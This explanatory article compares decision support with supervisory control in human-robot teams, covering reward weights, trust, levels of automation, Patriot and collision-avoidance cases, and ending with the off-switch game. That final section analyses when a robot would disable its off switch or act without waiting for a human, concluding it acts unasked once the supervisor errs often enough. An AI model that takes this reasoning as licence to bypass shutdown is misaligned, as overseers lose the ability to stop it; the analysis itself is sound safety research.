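# Decision support and supervisory control in human-robot teams: who makes the final choice and what that changes for value alignment

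## Background: robots, reward functions and human teammates

Human-robot teaming is the study and design of groups in which people and robots work on the same task, in settings such as factories, hospitals and military reconnaissance. In one arrangement, supervisory control, the robot acts on its own while a human watches, gives orders and may interrupt. In another, decision support, the robot recommends an action, but the human has final authority over which action the team carries out, even if the robot's calculations favour a different one.

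Much recent research on these teams concerns value alignment, which in this literature means the match between a robot's goals in a task and those of its human teammate. Most of this research assumes supervisory control. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that a robot in a decision support role, which can only advise, must also predict when the person will take its advice. A single example can introduce the ideas from reinforcement learning and psychology needed to judge that argument.

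### The search mission

The example comes from the experiments of Bhat and colleagues. A soldier and a robot search a town for armed gunmen, one site after another. Before each site a drone scans the building, and the robot gives the chance of a threat inside. The soldier can then enter behind an armoured robot, which protects her but takes time to deploy, or she can go straight in, which saves the time and risks an injury. (The armoured robot is only equipment here. "The robot" means the system that estimates the threat and computes what the team should do.)

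*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes the video-game version of the mission that participants played. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduces health by five points. One version of the mission had 40 sites, 23 of them with threats, and a 25-minute time limit. Somebody has to choose at each site whether to deploy the robot, because deploying it everywhere would use up ten of the 25 minutes and never deploying it would mean walking into 23 threats unprotected.

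Researchers usually write a task like this as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The definition that Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives has five parts:

- The states are the situations that can arise. In the mission, a state could record the current site, the reported chance of a threat, the soldier's health and the time left.
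- The actions are the available options, here deploying the armoured robot or going in without it.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Going in without protection at a site with a 70% threat leads, with probability 0.7, to a state with five fewer points of health.
- The reward function attaches a number to each step, higher for better results.
- The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

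"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters must therefore be included in the state. Bhat and colleagues model the mission this way, with the human's trust in the robot as the state, because bad advice at one site can affect how she treats advice at the next.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "deploy the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%". Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the sites do not affect one another and the costs stay fixed, this reduces to comparing two numbers at each site. A real time limit would complicate the calculation, because each minute matters more when few are left.

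### Why two people can rightly disagree

The mission has two goals that pull against each other, and the reward function has to say how they trade off. Bhat and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of losses:

$$\text{reward} = -\,(w_{\text{health}} \times \text{health lost}) - (w_{\text{time}} \times \text{time lost})$$

The reward weights, $w_{\text{health}}$ and $w_{\text{time}}$, set how much each goal counts and add up to 1. In the group's computer simulations, an unprotected encounter with a threat reduces health by 10 units, and a deployment uses 10 units of time. Nothing else reduces health or uses time.

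Ruth and Owen are imaginary soldiers. Ruth puts a weight of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on time, while Owen puts 0.4 on health and 0.6 on time. Their expected rewards at three sites are as follows.

| Action | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the armoured robot, any site | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| Go in without it, 70% chance of a threat | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| Go in without it, 30% chance of a threat | −2.4 | −1.2 |
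| Go in without it, 10% chance of a threat | −0.8 | −0.4 |

At the 70% site, Ruth should deploy the armoured robot, since a loss of 2.0 is better than an expected loss of 5.6. Owen should go straight in, because his expected loss from the risk is only 2.8, compared with a loss of 6.0 from waiting. They have the same information and neither has made a mistake. A better scan would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the threat.

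With both costs at 10 units, as in the table, deploying is worthwhile when the chance of a threat exceeds $w_{\text{time}} / w_{\text{health}}$. For Ruth that is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. For Owen it is 0.6/0.4, or 150%, so he never deploys, even when a gunman is certain to be inside. This apparent recklessness comes as much from the choice of units as from Owen's character. If an injury cost 50 units instead of 10, he would deploy at any site where the chance of a threat was above 30%.

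Value alignment here is the match between the robot's weights and the human's. Suppose the robot gives each goal a weight of 0.5. Its threshold is 100%, so its calculations favour going straight in wherever the threat is less than certain. Ruth would disagree with it at every site where the threat is above 25% and agree at the rest. Misaligned weights can therefore go unnoticed through a long run of low-threat sites.

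Bhat and colleagues restrict "value alignment" to goals within one task, whereas in general discussions of AI the phrase can cover a system's whole moral outlook. They also drop the assumption, common in earlier work, that there is one true reward function which the human knows and the robot has to discover. In their mission, the human and the robot each have their own weights, and neither set is defined as correct. If Ruth and the robot had the same weights, their values would be aligned, but they could still disagree about what to do if they estimated the threat differently.

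### Learning the weights from choices

To match Ruth's weights, a robot must first find out what they are. It could ask her, but people find it hard to put numbers on their priorities. Alternatively, it could use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from what she chooses or orders. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with rewards and looks for good behaviour.

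The idea grew out of control theory in the 1960s, and early versions assumed that people behave optimally, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). On that assumption, each choice is a hard constraint on a person's weights. If Ruth deploys the armoured robot at a 70% site, her time weight cannot be more than 70% of her health weight. But people make mistakes, and one careless entry at another site could contradict what the robot had inferred and leave no weights that fit her record.

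Researchers therefore moved to the noisily rational human, a model of a person who usually picks the better option and errs less often when more is at stake. The technical name is Boltzmann rationality. For the two options in the mission, the formula is:

$$P(\text{deploy}) = \frac{e^{\kappa R_{\text{deploy}}}}{e^{\kappa R_{\text{deploy}}} + e^{\kappa R_{\text{go in}}}}$$

Here each $R$ is the expected reward of an action under the person's own weights, and the rationality coefficient $\kappa$ sets how reliably she picks the action with the higher reward. At $\kappa = 0$ she picks either action with equal probability, and as $\kappa$ grows, her probability of error approaches zero.

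Bhat and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1 for their simulated humans. For Ruth at the 70% site, $e^{-2.0}$ is about 0.135 and $e^{-5.6}$ is about 0.004, so she deploys the armoured robot with probability 0.135/0.139, or 97%. At the 30% site, the two options are nearly equal for her (−2.0 and −2.4), so the probability drops to 60%.

The robot can learn about a teammate's weights from a single choice. Suppose a new teammate is equally likely to have Ruth's weights or Owen's, and deploys the armoured robot at a 70% site without advice. Someone with Ruth's weights does this 97% of the time, and someone with Owen's about 4%. Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities, about 25 to 1 in favour of Ruth's weights. The probability that the teammate is like Ruth rises from 50% to 96%.

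If the teammate had gone straight in at a 30% site, the probability would have fallen only to 29%, because Ruth often does that too. So the robot learns most at sites where people with different weights would clearly act differently. Bhat and Shi run the same kind of update over the whole range of possible health weights and use the average of the resulting distribution as the robot's estimate. Their participants received a recommendation before choosing. This makes the inference harder, because a person may deploy the armoured robot simply because that was the recommendation.

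### How far to believe the noisy model

The formula is convenient and has a principled justification. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive it for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the formula gives the one that assumes the least beyond it. They also show that it covers many kinds of evidence besides demonstrations, including physical corrections to a robot's movement and the decision to switch a robot off. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the formula to people who are still learning what is good for them.

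The 2022 work on rationality levels found that overestimating a person's rationality is particularly harmful to the inference. Suppose a teammate who is quite erratic, with $\kappa = 0.1$, goes straight in at a 70% site. The probability that she is like Ruth should fall from 50% to 41%. A robot that assumes $\kappa = 1$ will mistake her slip for a firm preference and cut the probability to under 3%.

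Habits are a deeper problem because the formula treats each error as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The standard model, if it takes her goal as known, still predicts route B for the fifth day. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate choices, so it can predict that she will repeat an error. In a cooperative cooking game, it predicted people's behaviour far more accurately than the standard model did. In the search mission, a soldier who skips the armoured robot out of habit may seem to care little about her health, and each repetition would make the robot more confident of this.

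*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that human motivation does not reduce entirely to preferences or utility functions. If so, even a perfect noise model would recover only part of what matters to Ruth. Two weights probably summarize a game about health and time fairly well, but they would be a poor summary of most real missions.

### Trust and following advice

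Ruth's weights describe what she wants but not what she thinks of the robot, which also matters when the robot gives advice. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives the usual definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human. The mathematical models of the search mission represent trust as a number from 0 to 1.

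Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. In the framework they adopt, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit. Each step can fail. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it or because switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. In the mission, Ruth may distrust the robot completely and still do what it recommends at site after site, because she would have done the same without it.

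*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists who received advice from an AI system, found that trust predicted how far they relied on the advice but explained only 5.8% of the variation between them. Trust and monitoring can also change at different times. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with a self-driving system that sometimes failed. The drivers' trust dropped immediately when the car swerved and recovered over time, but they stopped their extra monitoring of the road as soon as the failure ended.

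Counting how often people follow advice is a poor measure of trust unless the advice differs from what they would have done anyway. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to judge a medical case before showing them the AI system's advice. They counted people as relying on the advice only if they had first judged otherwise and then switched to it.

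At every site in the search mission, the robot can use its threat estimate and its weights to compute which action is best according to those weights. Ruth has her own weights and some degree of trust in the robot. At many sites both will favour the same action, but at a 70% site a robot with equal weights will rank going straight in highest, while Ruth wants the armoured robot. The action taken there depends on which of them makes the choice.

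## What separates supervising a robot from being advised by one

Under supervisory control, the robot runs the mission while Ruth only watches, and the team goes into the 70% site unprotected unless she stops it in time. Under decision support, the robot advises and the team waits at the door for Ruth's decision, which will probably be to deploy the armoured robot. Her weights, the robot's weights and the threat estimate are the same in both cases.

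Bhat and colleagues describe supervisory control as a human supervising a robot that does the work, and decision support as a robot making recommendations to a human who decides. Their supervisor can watch the robot and interrupt it, or leave it alone and work on her own task.

This difference affects how Bhat and colleagues define the robot's actions. At each site, the advising robot can recommend either using the armoured robot or not using it. Neither recommendation itself reduces health or takes time, so the reward depends only on what the human then does and whether a gunman is inside. A robot worker that decides to go in can calculate the expected reward of going in, but an adviser must also account for how likely the human is to go in after hearing the recommendation. Bhat and colleagues therefore call for a model of her behaviour.

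### Four questions to ask of any system

"Supervisor" and "decision maker" describe the human's role, and in many real systems the human fills both. These systems are easier to classify by who proposes the action, who carries it out, what happens if the human stays silent, and who can reverse the choice.

| Question | Supervisory control | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the action? | The robot, within the human's orders | The robot |
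| Who carries it out? | The robot | The human, or equipment that she commands |
| What happens on silence? | The action goes ahead | The action does not go ahead |
| Who can reverse the choice? | The human, by intervening in time | The human, who can override the recommendation or change her mind |

The robot proposes in both arrangements, so asking who proposes rarely distinguishes them. Asking who acts is a better guide, but it can mislead, because a machine may do the physical work after a human has made the choice. In the search mission, for instance, the armoured robot rolls out only when the soldier orders it to.

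The last row fits poorly with the common idea that decision support is the arrangement in which the human has the final say. Final authority is the power to settle which action the team carries out, and a supervisor who can always stop the robot in time has that power too. But she has no say while she is doing nothing. If Ruth looks away for a minute while supervising, the robot's weights determine what happens in that minute, whereas nobody enters the building if she looks away while being advised.

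What happens when the human doesn't respond therefore distinguishes supervising a robot from being advised by one more reliably than the other three questions do. The answer can still be hard to interpret because doing nothing also has consequences, such as using up the team's 25 minutes while it waits at the door.

A supervisor's authority also depends on time. Ruth can call the team back from the door, but she cannot take back an entry after a gunman has fired. With some machines, the human also lacks final authority within certain limits. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA study of how pilots and automatic systems should divide their work, compared two airliners. The flight computers of the Airbus A320 stop the pilot from exceeding certain bank and pitch angles unless he turns off parts of the system or flies below its cutoff values. In the McDonnell Douglas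 MD-11, the pilot can override the automatic protection by applying more force to the controls. Billings pointed out that hard limits like the A320's put designers, rather than pilots, in ultimate command.

### Levels of automation

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from undersea engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of remote underwater vehicles. Divers were approaching the limit of the depths at which they could work safely, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do unfamiliar jobs unaided. Supervisory control was a compromise in which a computer handled short stretches of the work and a person did the rest.

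For example, the operator of one MIT manipulator system from that period could store a list of commands for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, then start the whole sequence with one button. The arm carried on by itself unless he pulled on the control stick or pressed a stop button. At the end of the sequence, it gave control back to him and waited for him to act.

The supervisor of such a system also planned the work, sometimes by first testing an action on a computer model. In this older, broader sense, a person could both supervise a machine and take its advice. Bhat and colleagues use "supervisory control" more narrowly, for the part of the job in which the robot acts and the human observes.

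Sheridan and Verplank also ranked the ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer, on a scale of ten levels. Later writers usually give a condensed version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The line between advice and supervision falls in the middle:

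- At level 4, the computer suggests one action.
- At level 5, it carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
- At level 7, it acts and then tells her.

Decision support stops at level 5, where the machine does nothing if the human stays silent. At level 6 it acts unless she objects, which is already supervisory control. Level 7 also counts, provided she can still interrupt or correct the machine once she knows what it is doing. At higher levels the machine may not inform her, and she hardly supervises it.

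A machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and hardly any of another, which a single scale can't show. The 2000 model therefore divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

In the search mission, a drone scans and the robot uses the scan to estimate the chance of a threat, so the first two stages are almost fully automatic. At the third stage, the robot makes a suggestion and Ruth chooses. Her final authority covers only this stage. If the drone misreads a building and the robot reports a 10% chance of a threat when the true chance is 90%, Ruth still makes the final choice, but she will probably choose wrongly.

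### Management by consent and by exception

Aviation researchers call the modes on either side of the line between levels 5 and 6 management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, according to Billings, an automatic system works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or a critical procedure. Under management by exception, the system does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects.

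His example of consent was the A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. He knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way. At other times, the A320 follows its programmed route without requiring consent. A single machine can therefore need consent for one decision and act by exception on the next, so the four questions have to be asked about each decision separately.

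Billings favoured exploring consent further because it keeps pilots involved and lets them stop an action that looks wrong. He expected it to become more important as "smart" decision-making systems arrived. He worried that pilots would come to consent as a formality, as people may also do when they approve one request after another from a software agent. He thought that adding tasks just to keep pilots busy would not help, because pilots resent such tasks and find ways round them.

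He also remarked that, taken to its logical conclusion, the principle means that even the yaw damper on an older airliner, which automatically steadies the aircraft's side-to-side swing, works by consent. The pilot can switch it off, so by leaving it on he arguably agrees to it. This stretches the word too far, because nearly every machine has an off switch, and if leaving it alone counted as consent, nothing would be left to call management by exception. Consent has to mean a positive act that the machine requires before it proceeds.

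Consent in this stricter sense is a limited form of decision support, because the human can refuse the machine's proposal but may be unable to substitute another. With two options, as at each site in the search mission, refusing one amounts to choosing the other. Who makes the proposals matters more when there are twenty options, because a person who can only answer yes or no then depends heavily on which ones the machine proposes and in what order.

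Formal models of supervision can also include consent. In the off-switch game, the robot can choose to wait for the human's permission.

### Shared control and switching authority

Two other kinds of human-robot team resemble supervision or advice without being quite either. In shared control, the human and the machine both act on the same controls at the same time, and the system combines what they do. A simple version takes a weighted average:

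$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

Here each $u$ is a command, such as a steering angle, and $\lambda$ is the robot's share of the control. If a driver steers 10 degrees to the left, the computer's command is 2 degrees to the left and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the car steers 6 degrees to the left, an angle neither of them chose. The driver and the computer both propose an action and both help carry it out, and letting go of the wheel counts as just another input to the formula. The A320 also works partly like this, since its computers reshape the pilot's commands before they reach the control surfaces.

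Blending suits continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. Ruth and the robot could not use it at the door of a building, because there is no halfway point between deploying the armoured robot and leaving it behind.

The alternative is to trade control back and forth, with one party in charge at a time. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate which of the two better addresses the known pitfalls of automation in cars. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, prefer switching. They argue that many blending schemes rely on hand-tuned rules and need constant human input, which tires the operator over a long task.

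Flip-Team is a method for working out when control should pass between a human and a robot. While the human is in control, the robot cannot take over without her agreement. While the robot is in control, she can try to take over at any time, but she may not succeed. The model represents this with $p$, the probability that she gets control when the robot has not asked her to take it. This probability is high for an alert operator and low for one who is tired or very trusting.

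For a single decision, the logic takes two lines of algebra. Let $S$ be the future cost that the team would save by having the human in control, and let $h$ be what it costs her to step in, for instance in attention. Trying to take over yields the saving with probability $p$ and costs $h$ either way, so it is worthwhile when

$$p\,S \ge h, \quad\text{or}\quad S \ge \frac{h}{p}.$$

The human should try to take control when the expected benefit of her having it, multiplied by the probability $p$ that she gets it, is at least as large as the penalty for trying. If the penalty is 2 units and $p$ is 0.5, the benefit must be at least 4 units. If $p$ falls to 0.2, the benefit must be at least 10 units, so the robot stays in control even when it makes larger errors.

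The robot can also ask her to take over. If it asks and she intervenes, she is certain to get control, but the request carries a penalty, $a$. Asking is better than leaving her to intervene alone, or at least as good, when $(1-p)S$ is at least $a$. A request is therefore worth more when she is less likely to get control by herself.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on keeping a quadrotor drone at a set height. Switching between the human and the autonomous controller scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. They have not yet fitted $p$ to real operators' behaviour, so the result supports the mathematics more than any claim about people.

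The presence of $p$ weakens one way of stating the contrast between the two arrangements. A supervised robot also benefits from predicting what the human will do, because its plans depend on whether she will step in. Both kinds of robot therefore need a model of human behaviour, though an adviser can do less without one. Flip-Team also assumes that the human and the robot minimize exactly the same cost, so it cannot represent a pair like Ruth and the robot, whose weights differ. The model of Bhat and colleagues can represent different weights, but its robot never acts.

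### A missile battery that fires unless someone stops it

The American Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes both in *Patriot Wars* (2017). At the decision to fire, the modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the computer proposes the target, the machine launches the missile, and the operator can abort the missile in flight. The automatic mode is far more automated in other respects, because its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for defence against nuclear missiles, and gives operators few points at which to influence it.

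The classification depends on what the system does if the operator does nothing. Semi-automatic Patriot is decision support, even though the machine carries out the choice, and automatic Patriot is supervisory control. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) sort the modes the same way, calling them management by consent and management by exception.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. After the first incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In effect, the system would no longer fire if its operators did nothing, even though it was still in automatic mode.

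Then radar interference produced a false missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the units below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the track had been, and its seeker locked on to the F-18.

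The order worked as consent, although the man who gave it did not intend to consent to anything. A default of "no" protects people only if they know which of their actions the machine will treat as a "yes". An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement after launch, which meant holding him responsible for failing to reverse a choice he did not know he had made. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning reflected hindsight bias.

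Hawley goes further and concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require, because people are bad at staying vigilant for hours and at judging when to step in. The crew of a Patriot in automatic mode can in principle always reverse the machine's choice, but his experience suggests that one should not count on them to do so.

Requiring consent for every shot also has a drawback, because permission may come too late. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with specific authorization. Iraqi missiles of the types listed in the MIT slides flew for three to seven minutes, and Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission. He judged that the rule had effectively removed Patriot from combat.

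### A collision warning that the pilot must obey

Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, gives the pilot instructions, called resolution advisories, to climb, descend or avoid certain manoeuvres. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) requires this system on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. It defines a resolution advisory as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre", or a restriction on manoeuvres.

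The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The advisory is therefore more binding than decision support, even though the word "recommending" suggests otherwise.

In this case, the difference between decision support and supervisory control depends on who carries out the action. When the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre himself, the arrangement is decision support, because the aircraft flies on as before if he does nothing. On some Airbus aircraft, such as the A380 and the A350, the autopilot can fly the same advisory itself. That is supervisory control, because the aircraft climbs or descends unless the pilot intervenes.

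The rule limits what the pilot may do, but he can still do otherwise. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) states that the equipment does not diminish the crew's authority or its responsibility for a safe flight. Earlier FAA guidance, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, warned that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

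The pilot's discretion is restricted for a good reason. When both aircraft have the equipment, the two systems coordinate their instructions, so one crew may be told to climb while the other is told to descend. A pilot who follows his own judgement can disrupt a plan that depends on both crews. The rule also changes what an adviser would need to know about the pilot, because whether he climbs will depend at least as much on his training and the law as on his trust in the machine or how he weighs delay against danger.

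### A recommendation with a timer

Suppose a screen at the 70% site recommends going in, and the team will go in after ten seconds unless Ruth objects. The message is worded as advice, but this is supervisory control because the team goes in if Ruth says nothing. It is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

How much the timer matters depends on how often the human stays silent. Let $q$ be the probability that Ruth answers before the ten seconds are up, and let $r$ be the probability that she agrees with the recommendation if she does answer. The chance that the recommended action goes ahead is then:

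$$\text{if she must approve: } qr \qquad\qquad \text{if she must object: } 1 - q(1-r)$$

Requiring Ruth to object rather than approve raises the chance that the team goes in unprotected by exactly $1-q$, the probability that she is silent, whatever her values are. Under the noisy model, Ruth chooses to go in at a 70% site about 3% of the time, if the recommendation itself does not sway her. If she answers in time in 60% of cases, the team goes in unprotected about 2% of the time when she must approve and 42% of the time when she must object.

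If Ruth always answers in time, $q$ is 1 and the two arrangements lead to the same actions. A long timer and an attentive human can therefore make level 6 behave almost like level 5. The calculation assumes that $q$ is the same in both arrangements, but it may not be. Someone who knows that the team will move without her might watch the screen more closely, or she might take the countdown as a sign that she doesn't need to watch.

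The timer also changes the consequences of misaligned weights. Suppose the robot's weights differ from Ruth's and she doesn't respond. If the robot needs her approval, the team wastes time standing at the door, whereas with the timer the team goes in without protection.

### A credit score that settles a loan

The German credit agency SCHUFA uses personal data to calculate how likely someone is to repay a debt and sells the resulting scores to lenders. One applicant who was denied a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights of the factors secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

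Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them significantly. This right did not apply to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, if its credit score was only a recommendation to the lender. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time.

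The Court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could not have used these rules to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would not have known enough to give one.

Formally, this is decision support. SCHUFA proposes and the bank carries out, but no loan contract exists unless the bank acts, and the bank may lend to someone with a poor score. The classification depends on who can reverse the choice, and the Court considered both whether lenders had that power and how they used it. For applicants with low scores, a bank of this kind has an adherence level close to 1, meaning it follows the recommendation almost every time. The adherence level does not show whether the bank examined each case and agreed with the score or whether its staff fell into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without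 checking it. In either case, the bank has final authority by definition, since it could approve the next applicant with a low score. Because the bank almost never uses that power, it does little for the applicant, and the Court had to decide what that applicant was legally entitled to.

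## Value alignment when the robot acts and the human supervises

The designer of a supervised robot has to model what the human wants and how reliable her orders and interventions are. The best-known models, from the University of California, Berkeley, assume that there is one true reward function and that the human knows it. Bhat and colleagues later dropped this assumption.

### One reward that only the human knows

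In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. They see two flaws in simply inferring a person's reward function and giving it to the robot. First, a robot that watched someone get coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare supplies are.

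In their game, the human and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which plays the same role as the reward weights in the search mission. The human sees $\theta$ at the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches her. Because they share the reward, both benefit when she teaches the robot about $\theta$ and it learns from her, even though the game has no explicit rules for teaching or learning.

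Their example is a human who wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. She goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples:

| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
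| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn but can show the robot that she values the two about equally, and the team gains about 4. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes every demonstration is an attempt to do the task as well as possible will therefore misread a good teacher.

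Demonstrations chosen to inform the robot also beat expert demonstrations on every measure in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In one case the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this one reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which a single decision maker cannot see the whole state. The robot needs to remember only its current belief about $\theta$. The reduction assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint plan in advance, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a human to follow one.

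### A cook who knows that the robot is learning

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models the human more realistically. She is noisily rational and "pedagogic", which means she considers what the robot will learn from each of her actions. The robot is "pragmatic", which means it interprets her actions knowing that she is aware it is learning. Each one's best behaviour depends on the other's, so the method works backwards from the end of the task to find a pair of behaviours that respond well to each other.

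In a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning observes the same actions but fails to work out the recipe.

With four possible recipes, the team cooked the right one this often:

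| Human's rationality coefficient | Standard method | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the human is very erratic, because her hints are as noisy as her other actions. The 97% figure is also probably optimistic for real kitchens, since the simulated human taught in the way the robot expected. Real people may teach less or use a different convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the red object" if both sides understood it that way. A real cook who waits may also be distracted, which makes her waiting hard to interpret.

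### The off-switch game

These models describe how a robot learns what the human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when the robot would let the human switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight, for example by disabling its off switch. It can tell the human what it would like to do and wait for her response. Or it can switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, where $U$ is what the action is worth to her:

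| Robot's move | If she chooses "off" | If she chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $U$ | $U$ |
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows $U$, the action's utility to her, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If she is rational, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. By Theorem 1, waiting for her decision is then never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative.

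The proof is short. Waiting for a rational human yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it yields the larger of the two every time. Acting always yields $U$ and switching off always yields 0, and neither can beat the larger of the two. The same holds on average:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for the human supervisor's decision yields 6 on average, 4 more than acting, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

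The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on $U$. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would yield 1 on average, compared with 2 for acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot that lightning might strike. The lightning carries no information about whether the action is good, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed. The theorem also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth, and it can fail when the robot and the human each know something the other does not.

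### A supervisor who makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the robot's best move for a human with any pattern of errors. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting in the example yields

$$0.6(1-e)(10) - 0.4e(10) = 6 - 10e.$$

With an error rate of 10%, waiting still yields an expected reward of 5. At 40%, it yields 2, the same as acting. Above 40%, a robot that maximizes expected reward acts without asking.

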